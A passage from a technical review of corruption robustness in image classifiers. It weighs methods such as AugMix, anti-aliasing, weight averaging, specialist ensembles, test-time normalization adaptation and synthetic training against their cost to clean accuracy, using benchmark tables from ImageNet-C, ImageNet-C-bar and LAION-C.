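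$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2),$$

where the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the three predictions disagree:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\Vert M]\big),\qquad M=\tfrac13(p_{\text{orig}}+p_1+p_2).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}[p\Vert M]=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/M_k)$, where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both blends, with the rest going to "cat". The average $M$ is 0.7 for "dog", and the divergence is about 0.05. The divergence is zero when all three predictions agree.

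The task loss depends only on the clean image, as in the stability training of Zheng and colleagues. This should protect clean accuracy, but not completely, because a network can also reduce the disagreement between its predictions by making its clean predictions less confident. This may be why clean accuracy fell when Modas and colleagues added the same disagreement term to PRIME.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how each part of the method affects a WideResNet. The table shows the network's average error on corrupted images, in per cent.

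| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random operations and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Random operations and mixing | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| All three (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The random operations account for most of the improvement. Mixing adds more than the consistency loss does, and the two work well together.

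This test covers only corrupted images. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison of four architectures, AugMix lowered the average clean error from 5.4% to 5.1%, although the error rose slightly for one network.

On ImageNet, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6% and lowered its mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. Both mCEs are higher than those in other papers, so the test setup probably differed. A network trained with AugMix's image operations, but without mixing or the consistency loss, reached 76.4% clean accuracy and an mCE of 76.1, so the operations alone account for only 0.3 points of the 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy.

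Training length may explain part of the rest, because Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix for 180 passes through the data, twice the standard 90. The 90-pass version in *Suppress and Diversify* gained only 0.5 points, but it probably also left out the consistency loss, which may explain some of the difference.

### Filtering before subsampling

Convolutional networks shrink their internal images several times, usually by keeping every second value in each direction. This subsampling can turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one, an effect called aliasing. The same effect makes a wheel seem to spin backwards on film when the camera takes too few frames per second.

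Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the problem with the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a signal, takes the larger value of each pair and gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one position, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The remedy splits max-pooling into its two operations and puts a blur between them:

$$\text{Subsample}\circ\text{Max}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Subsample}\circ\text{Blur}\circ\text{Max}.$$

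With a blur that weights three neighbouring values 1, 2, 1, the two results become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer to each other. The same blur works for other layers that subsample.

Yin and colleagues found that a low-pass filter in front of the network lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 points. Zhang's filter comes after a layer has already used the fine detail to compute its output. It mainly removes variation that is too fine for the smaller image to represent and that subsampling would otherwise distort, which is probably why it does so little harm.

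In Zhang's ImageNet tests, anti-aliasing raised clean accuracy for every architecture. ResNet-50 gained 0.7 to 0.9 points, and its mCE fell from 76.4 to 75.2 with the weakest filter and to 73.4 with the strongest. Rusak and colleagues measured 77.0% clean accuracy for an anti-aliased ResNet-50, against 76.1% for the ordinary network, and 41.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, against 39.2%. Excluding the three noise types, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 42.3% to 44.2%. These robustness gains are small; AugMix raised ImageNet-C accuracy about four times as much in the same comparison.

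The gain in clean accuracy from filtering may depend on the rest of the training. On CIFAR-10, filtering raised a VGG network's clean accuracy from 91.6% to as much as 93.2% when the training images were not shifted. When they were randomly shifted, accuracy was 93.4% without filtering and between 93.1% and 93.4% with the strongest filters. Filtering makes a network less sensitive to small shifts, so it helps less when training on shifted images already does this.

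Filtering adds no weights, but it adds computation, because a layer that used to skip every second position now has to compute all of them before the blur. Zhang therefore left the first subsampling layer of the ResNets unfiltered. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) replaces the fixed blur with one that the network adjusts for each part of the image.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

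Fine-tuning a network for robustness moves its weights from their starting values $\theta_0$ to new values $\theta_1$. WiSE-FT, a method from 2021, uses weights somewhere between the two:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a weight that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards becomes 0.4. *Model soups* (2022) extends the idea by averaging the weights of several networks fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings. Both methods produce a single network, so classifying an image takes no extra computation.

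In the one-weight example in the section on capacity, a value halfway between the two optima removes most of the penalty on both kinds of image, which suggests why averaging weights could preserve clean accuracy. *Model Stock* (2024) instead proposes that fine-tuned weights scatter around a centre and that averaging brings them closer to it. If two sets of weights scatter independently and equally widely, averaging them halves the expected squared distance from the centre.

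Most tests of these methods use natural shifts, but *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) includes results on ImageNet-C. It fine-tunes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on other image collections. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | ImageNet-C | Changed brightness only |
| --- | --- | --- |
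| Before fine-tuning | 46.6 | 71 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNetV2 | 47.0 | 72 |
| Model soup for ImageNetV2 | 48.0 | 73 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet-Sketch | 23.3 | 41 |
| WiSE-FT for ImageNet-Sketch | 41.5 | 66 |

Brightness changes usually harm a classifier less than any other corruption in the benchmark, so the last column gives a rough idea of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on drawings severely damaged the network, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones undid most of the damage. The averaged network was still worse than the original on both measures. The soup for ImageNetV2, which combined the original network with three fine-tuned versions, was slightly better than the original. Neither case involved fine-tuning for robustness to corruptions.

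Two studies mix ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trains one network with a few separate parameters for clean and adversarial images, much like AdvProp's separate normalization layers, and then averages those parameters. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was highest at an intermediate mix. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), the best mix depended on the corruption. As pixelation and JPEG compression became more severe, the best mix gave less weight to the ordinary network and more to an adversarially trained one. No single mix is therefore best for every corruption, and one chosen for severe corruption is likely to lower clean accuracy.

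*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) tries to improve a single fine-tuned network by editing its weights before averaging them with WiSE-FT. For a CLIP-based network, this gave better trade-offs between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy than WiSE-FT alone on every dataset tested.

### Combining two specialists

Training on noise tends to make a network more accurate on images with high-frequency corruptions but less accurate on clean images and fog. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) accept this tradeoff in a network trained for high-frequency corruptions, and compensate by averaging its predicted probabilities with those of a second network trained for low-frequency ones.

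The high-frequency specialist has an extra loss term that penalises differences between neighbouring values in the first layer's output $F$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}\big(|F_{c,i,j+1}-F_{c,i,j}|+|F_{c,i+1,j}-F_{c,i,j}|\big).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $c$ indexes the channel, and $i$ and $j$ index the position. The extra term, total variation, smooths the output, so noise affects the later layers less. This specialist then gets further training on images with Gaussian noise and blur, and the low-frequency one on images with altered contrast.

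Averaging the two networks' probabilities helps because the more confident network has more influence. Suppose that, on a clean image of a terrier, the high-frequency specialist assigns 45% to "terrier" and 50% to "spaniel", while the other network assigns 80% and 10%. The average is 62.5% for "terrier" and 30% for "spaniel", so the combined prediction is correct.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, in per cent, for ResNet-18 networks.

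| Classifier | Clean images | Corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AugMix network | 88.2 | 59.1 |
| Low-frequency specialist | 88.2 | 60.9 |
| High-frequency specialist | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| Two AugMix networks | 89.1 | 60.9 |
| Two networks, each trained on noise, blur and contrast as well | 89.0 | 71.0 |
| Both specialists | 88.3 | 74.1 |

The high-frequency specialist is 4.2 points less accurate on clean images than the AugMix network, but the pair of specialists is slightly more accurate. Combining two networks usually helps, which hides a small loss of clean accuracy from specialising. In a fairer comparison, with the two networks that both trained on all the same alterations, the specialists lose 0.7 points on clean images and gain 3.1 on corrupted ones.

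Training on contrast changes did not lower clean accuracy, and it helped with fog, frost and brightness. It may have worked better than the failed "fog noise" experiment of Yin and colleagues because changing a photograph's contrast leaves its structure intact.

On full ImageNet, Saikia and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks and added DeepAugment to the training.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
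| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| One network with AugMix and DeepAugment | 75.8 | 53.6 |
| Two such networks | 76.0 | 51.9 |
| Two such networks, one with the smoothing term | 76.4 | 49.7 |
| Both full specialists | 77.3 | 47.9 |

The last row has an advantage over the others because its specialists had extra training and trained on Gaussian noise and contrast changes, which are both in ImageNet-C. The row above it doesn't have this overlap with ImageNet-C. Compared with two identically trained networks, the smoothing term alone lowered mCE by 2.2 and raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

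Every image has to pass through two networks, which doubles the computation and the memory for weights. According to Zhang, ResNet-101, which needs roughly as much computation as two ResNet-50s, has 1.2 points more clean accuracy than one ResNet-50. The specialists match that gain and have a far lower mCE than an ordinary ResNet-50. The comparison does not include a ResNet-101 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which would be a stronger competitor.

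### Adapting normalization statistics to the test images

Fog or noise shifts the mean and variance of a network's channels, so the statistics that batch normalization stored during training no longer fit. A program can correct them with a few unlabelled test images, without changing any weights. Modas and colleagues use the formula

$$\hat z=\frac{N}{N+n}\,z_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,z_t ,$$

where $z_s$ is a stored statistic, $z_t$ is the same statistic measured on $n$ test images, and $N$ sets how much weight the stored value keeps.

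For example, suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on training images and 2 on foggy ones. With $n=8$ and $N=16$, the new estimate is 0.67, which removes a third of the shift. With $N=0$, the estimate comes entirely from the test images and is close to 2.

Clean test images have nearly the same statistics as the training images, so adapting to them should change little. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, in per cent. The third column gives the number of corrupted images used for adaptation. The last column gives results for adaptation to a single clean image with $N=16$.

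| Training | Corrupted, no adaptation | Corrupted, adapted | Clean, no adaptation | Clean, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 49.7 | 63.9 (400 images) | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| AugMix | 60.7 | 73.0 (400 images) | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| DeepAugment | 67.7 | 72.7 (8 images) | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| PRIME | 71.6 | 75.3 (8 images) | 85.9 | 85.7 |

A stronger form of adaptation raised the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images by 14.2 points. The mildest form, which gives the test image a weight of only 1/17, changed clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points, or 20 of the 5,000 test images. This clean result doesn't show how the stronger form would affect clean images.

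If a channel's mean varies between clean images with standard deviation $s$, then by the formula, measuring it on $n$ randomly chosen clean images typically moves the estimate about $s\sqrt n/(N+n)$ away from its correct value.

| $n$ | $N$ | Share of a corruption's shift removed | Typical error on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 6% | $0.06\,s$ |
| 8 | 16 | 33% | $0.12\,s$ |
| 400 | 0 | 100% | $0.05\,s$ |
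| 8 | 0 | 100% | $0.35\,s$ |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | $1.00\,s$ |

Replacing the stored statistics with those of a clean batch does little harm only if the batch is large. With a single image and no weight on the stored statistics ($N=0$), adaptation removes the entire difference between the image's mean and the stored mean, including the part that comes from the image's content. Keeping some weight on the stored statistics limits this error but also corrects less of the shift caused by corruption.

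The calculation also assumes that the images in a batch are unrelated. Consecutive camera frames often show the same scene, so even a large batch of them may have unusual statistics because of the scene's content.

Adapting to a test batch that mixes clean and corrupted images can lower accuracy on the clean ones. The shared statistics fit neither group, as in training with mixed batches, but at test time the weights are fixed, so the later layers can't learn to compensate. Statistics taken from a foggy batch also will not suit a clean image that arrives later.

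Saikia and colleagues applied the method to full ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2, lower than the 65.3 of an AugMix network without adaptation. The mCE of the pair of specialists fell from 47.9 to 41.2. These scores are not directly comparable with those of methods that never use test images, because adaptation requires a set of images with the corruption in question.

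### Synthetic and stylized training images

Training on stylized images may lower clean accuracy because stylization replaces useful textures. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) apply more of the stylization to synthetic images than to real ones, since the textures in synthetic images are often unrealistic already.

They take a million labelled images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and replace about half of the original images in each training pass with them. A program then repaints some of both kinds in the style of random paintings. It converts the image and the painting into internal features $c$ and $s$ of a trained network, and gives the image's features the painting's mean and standard deviation in each channel:

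$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s).$$

A second network turns the result back into a picture. Many images also go through TrivialAugment.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for a WideResNet-28-4. For each dataset, the first number is for clean images and the second for the 15 usual corruptions.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
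| Ordinary | 94.6 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 48.1 | 62.0 / 24.7 |
| AugMix | 95.8 / 86.6 | 78.8 / 63.0 | 62.4 / 36.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 96.8 / 87.1 | 81.9 / 65.0 | 68.0 / 39.6 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and patch noise | 96.8 / 91.7 | 81.8 / 71.2 | 69.2 / 40.3 |
| Synthetic images only added | 95.8 / 72.8 | 80.3 / 51.1 | 73.4 / 33.4 |
| Synthetic images, stylization and TrivialAugment | 96.7 / 91.4 | 82.4 / 71.1 | 73.1 / 49.3 |

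Siedel and colleagues' full method raised both clean and corrupted accuracy on every dataset. But on the two CIFAR datasets, a combination of simple image alterations did about as well without synthetic or stylized images. Siedel and colleagues also tried adding noise and random erasing, which blanks out part of an image, to their method. It then reached 92.4% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 72.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but its clean accuracy was 0.4 and 0.6 points lower, respectively, than that of the simple combination.

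The advantage is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, at 3.8 points on clean images and 8.9 on corrupted ones. Part of it may come from the generator that made this dataset's synthetic images, which was trained on a small-image version of the full ImageNet. That version has many more photographs of the same classes than Tiny ImageNet does.

Adding stylization to training with synthetic images and TrivialAugment changed clean accuracy only slightly, from 82.3% to 82.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.7% to 73.1% on Tiny ImageNet, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by 4.5 and 2.4 points. In another CIFAR-100 test, stylizing 40% of the synthetic images gave the highest clean accuracy. This fits the idea that replacing unrealistic textures makes synthetic images more useful. All the accuracies in the table are the best of three runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

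Each training pass took 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as in ordinary training. NoisyMix, another method, which uses AugMix's consistency loss, took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long because the network has to process three versions of every image.

The largest network Siedel and colleagues tested was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took a version pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 88.5% with both the simple alterations and their method, but their method raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 57.7% to 62.0%. They did not test the method on full ImageNet, so it has not been shown to keep clean accuracy there.

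## Whether the trade-off holds across models and beyond ImageNet-C

Most of the results so far compare a network with a more robust version of itself. But across different networks, those with higher clean accuracy usually have higher corruption accuracy too, as the early results from AlexNet to ResNet showed.

The two findings are compatible because networks differ in accuracy by much more than a robustness method changes the accuracy of any one network. The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for four networks of increasing size.

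| Network | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: corrupted | Robust: clean | Robust: corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 32 | 69 | 40 |
| B | 76 | 39 | 75 | 47 |
| C | 80 | 46 | 79 | 54 |
| D | 84 | 54 | 83 | 62 |

In every row, the method lowers clean accuracy by one point and raises corruption accuracy by eight. Yet across all eight models the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.84, because moving from A to D raises both by a lot. A plot of many models therefore can't show whether a method lowers clean accuracy. Even if a method does lower it, more accurate networks aren't necessarily less robust.

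### Effective robustness

A new model may do better on altered images simply because it does better on all images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to separate the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They take many standard models, trained without any robustness method, and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that curve:

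$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

The curve is a straight line after both accuracies $p$ have been converted to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keeps its predictions between 0 and 100%.

The robust version of network B has 75% clean accuracy and 47% corruption accuracy. If we assume for simplicity that the curve is a straight line between the ordinary networks A and B, the predicted corruption accuracy at 75% clean accuracy is 37.8%, so the robust B has an effective robustness of 9.2 points. However, its corruption accuracy is only 8 points higher than the ordinary B's. The other 1.2 points come from the drop in B's clean accuracy, which lowered the prediction.

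Effective robustness thus rewards a loss of clean accuracy, a weakness it shares with relative mCE. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model with 80% clean and 75% shifted accuracy and another with 90% and 76%. They call the first more robust, although the second is more accurate on both test sets. To guard against such useless gains, they also report relative robustness, which is the robust model's shifted accuracy minus that of the model it came from. They recommend a method only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

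The precaution matters. One of their tests uses video frames and counts a model as correct only if it classifies every frame near a chosen one correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. Even when both scores are positive, a model may have lost clean accuracy, as network B did.

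### How far corruption robustness carries over to new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 trained ImageNet models in 213 settings. The models include 78 standard ones, 86 that use a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. The settings include 38 types of corruption and seven natural shifts, some of which use video frames.

Several robustness methods gave models substantial effective robustness to corruptions, but little of it carried over to ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test images. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

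If a method lowers clean accuracy and adds no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, it moves a model down the curve, so the model also loses accuracy on the new photographs. A user whose images are mostly undamaged but come from new places and cameras may therefore lose accuracy without gaining anything in return.

Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but its effect was small and unreliable. The large Noisy Student model lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the curve. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection of 300 million images did slightly worse than the curve predicted.

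ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings and other renditions, is an exception. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. Both methods change textures and colours heavily, which may help with paintings more than with new photographs. So whether robustness to corruptions carries over depends on the shift, and an average over many corruptions predicts this poorly. Accuracy under changed brightness or Gaussian blur predicted accuracy under natural shifts better than most other corruptions did, but models trained on those two alterations had no substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

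### Where clean accuracy predicts corruption accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same kind of curve on other datasets, with more than 3,000 trained models. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on fog and 94% on changed brightness. For Gaussian noise it accounted for only 44%. (These figures also apply to converted accuracies, here with the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the bell curve's cumulative distribution.)

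On fog, changing a network's size, settings, amount of training data or length of training moved it along the line relating clean accuracy to fog accuracy, but not off it. Most differences between ordinary models are of these kinds, which is a large part of why clean and corruption accuracy rise together across models. A robustness method, by contrast, aims to move a network off the line.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Each of two classes is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres a little in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

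$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}),$$

with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy has about 81.5% under the shift, and one with 95% has about 87.5%. How the classifier reached its clean accuracy makes no difference.

The rule fails if the noise is equally strong in every direction but the clouds are not round. Suppose one classifier uses a coarse feature with class means of $\pm 2$ and a standard deviation of 2, and another uses a fine feature with class means of $\pm 0.2$ and a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

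| Feature | Clean | Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | Noise half as strong as the feature's own variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | 84.1 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| Fine | 84.1 | 64.5 | 81.4 |

The classifiers are equally accurate on clean data, but the same amount of noise barely affects the coarse feature and swamps the fine one. Noise scaled to each feature's own variation affects both equally. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that varies in the same pattern as the images. Clean accuracy then accounted for 93% of the variation in models' accuracy on the noisy images, up from 44%.

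This result agrees with the fine-detail explanation of the clean-accuracy cost. Two networks with the same clean accuracy can rely on fine detail to different degrees, and their accuracies then differ under pixel noise. The results are less clear for other corruptions. All of them follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues don't know why.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can make clean and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated. The two may also have no linear relation. On a medical dataset of tissue images, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital.

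### Architecture and training recipe

Comparisons between architectures often mix the effects of a network's design with those of its training. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this in *Robust ART* by training 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same basic augmentation. In most families, larger networks did better on both clean images and ImageNet-C, and ResNeXt-101 did best overall on both. Among small networks designed for phones, larger versions were not always more robust.

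Convolutional networks did better on ImageNet-C than vision transformers of similar size. Other studies had found the opposite. Tang and colleagues attribute this to heavy augmentation, which transformers usually get but which those studies did not give the convolutional networks.

A different training recipe can raise both clean and corruption accuracy without any robustness method. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, raised a small MobileNetV3's clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.2 to 36.5. Tang and colleagues define this score as 100 minus mCE, but their ResNet-50 scores 41.4, which would mean an mCE of 58.6, far below the usual 76.7. They may have left out the division by AlexNet's error, in which case the score is corruption accuracy.

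The training recipe also changes how much clean accuracy a given method loses. The results below are from Tang and colleagues, who trained networks on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Mixer-B/16 processes image patches as a transformer does, but combines them in a simpler way.

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy, ordinary → half adversarial (%) | ImageNet-C score |
| --- | --- | --- |
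| Mixer-B/16, basic augmentation | 62.6 → 68.3 | 26.6 → 38.4 |
| ViT-B/16, basic augmentation | 66.7 → 70.0 | 30.0 → 42.3 |
| ViT-B/16, strong augmentation | 75.1 → 74.7 | 41.5 → 48.5 |

Training on adversarial images raised the transformer's clean accuracy by 3.3 points with basic augmentation, but lowered it by 0.4 points with a recipe better suited to transformers. The comparison is not exact, because the attack in the basic recipe could change each pixel by 32 times as much. A likely reason for the difference is that the basic recipe let the network overfit, so any extra variety helped.

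A weak baseline can make a method seem not to lower clean accuracy. The strong recipe alone had almost the same ImageNet-C score as the basic recipe with adversarial images (41.5 against 42.3), and its clean accuracy was 5.1 points higher.

### Corruptions unlike those of ImageNet-C

If a method pays for its robustness with clean accuracy, the gain should extend to corruptions that nobody had in mind when designing it. Mintun and colleagues had found that augmentations help most with test corruptions that resemble them. Their measure of similarity is

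$$d(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\rVert,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large random sample of alterations from the training scheme $p_a$, $p_c$ is the test corruption, and $f$ is the average shift that an alteration causes in a trained network's last hidden layer.

The formula uses the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar examples are enough to keep error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. A broad training scheme can therefore protect against many corruptions by including alterations similar to each, even if each kind of alteration is rare.

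ImageNet-C̄ tests methods on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Its ten corruptions were the furthest from ImageNet-C's among 30 new candidates, which included warps, blurs, colour distortions and obscuring patterns. The ten include checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and the distortion of light through rippling water. Their severities were set so that an ordinary network performs about equally well on both benchmarks, and the selection was fixed before any augmentation method's performance was examined.

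The table shows how many points of accuracy each method added to an ordinary ResNet-50 on the two benchmarks. Rusak and colleagues introduced adversarial noise training.

| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ | Share of the gain that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized plus ordinary images | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
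| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Patch Gaussian had matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, but it alters images only by adding noise, and few of the new corruptions resemble noise. The methods that alter images in many ways kept more than half of their gains.

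The new benchmark isn't harder for robust networks in general. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer, showed no consistent drop from ImageNet-C to the new benchmark, and three of them did better on the new one. But the averages depend on a few corruptions. Without one kind of noise and the checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were at most 0.2 points better than ordinary training, and AugMix was about three points better.

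The less a method improves accuracy on corrupted images, the more common those images must be to offset its loss of clean accuracy. Mintun and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for these networks, but we can roughly estimate this threshold from the losses other groups measured for the same methods on a ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian loses 0.4 points of clean accuracy, which it makes up when about 4% of images have corruptions like those of ImageNet-C, or about 27% if the corruptions are like those of ImageNet-C̄. Stylized training loses 1.5 points, and its threshold rises from about 21% to 44%. DeepAugment with AugMix loses 0.3 points, and its threshold rises only from 1.7% to 3.1%.

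### Corruptions that web-trained models have not seen

ImageNet-C tests unfamiliar corruptions only if the training images are clean. Many recent models learn from billions of web images collected with little filtering, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore no longer out-of-distribution for such models. A high score could come from good generalisation or from training on similar corruptions.

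They searched LAION, a public web collection of this kind, and easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. They built a benchmark, LAION-C, from six artificial distortions they expected to be very rare on the web. LAION was about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C on a standard measure of distance between image collections, computed from a CLIP network's internal features.

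Li and colleagues also point out that models do much worse on LAION-C. This is weaker evidence, because the team set the strongest distortions so that people or a vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Such images would be hard even for a model trained on the same distortion.

LAION-C has about 131,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", with five strengths of each distortion. For comparison, 19 people each classified 600 images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose a class. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the best result among 18 models on each distortion.

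| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image and its colour channels sideways | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short vertical strokes | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
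| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small pieces of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best models roughly equalled the best people on the first three distortions and far surpassed them on the others. Li and colleagues take this as a reversal of earlier studies, in which people were much more robust than networks. Each person saw only two distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six. The models may also succeed in a different way from people. Stickers cover 66% to 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models classify many of these images from what remains of the background.

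Models with higher clean accuracy again tend to be more accurate on LAION-C. The clean accuracies below are for ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, so the difference between the two columns doesn't meaningfully measure the drop in accuracy. EVA is a family of large vision transformers.

| Model | Images used before training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
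| DenseNet-161 | None | 77.3 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | None | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| ViT-B | Full ImageNet collection | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION | 87.6 | 42.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ViT-H | LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| EVA-02-L | 38 million images | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| EVA-G | 30 million images | 89.8 | 67.5 |

Clean accuracy and robustness are only loosely related. The modern ResNet-50 is 3.9 points more accurate than DenseNet-161 on clean images but no better on LAION-C. ConvNeXt-B, despite its web-scale training, is more accurate than ViT-B on clean images but less accurate on distorted ones. Among the strongest models, a one-point difference in clean accuracy is little help in predicting which will do better on an unfamiliar distortion.

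### Fine-tuning large pretrained models for robustness

These comparisons don't show whether making a large pretrained model more robust still lowers its clean accuracy. Answering that requires testing a model before and after fine-tuning it for robustness. Li and colleagues did this with the ViT-H in the table, using more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. They wanted to check that the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified correctly.

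Average accuracy on LAION-C rose by 30.5 points, from 57.2% to 87.7%, while clean accuracy on the 16 broad classes fell by 0.6 points, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The clean loss looks larger as a change in error rate, which rose from 0.2% to 0.8%.

Li and colleagues measured a loss of clean accuracy in a large web-trained model, but the result is hard to generalise. The model trained on the same distortions used in the test, which exaggerates the gain in robustness. Using 16 classes probably understates the loss, because confusing two breeds of dog does not count as an error. The study also didn't include a second copy fine-tuned on undistorted images for the same time, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the distortions.

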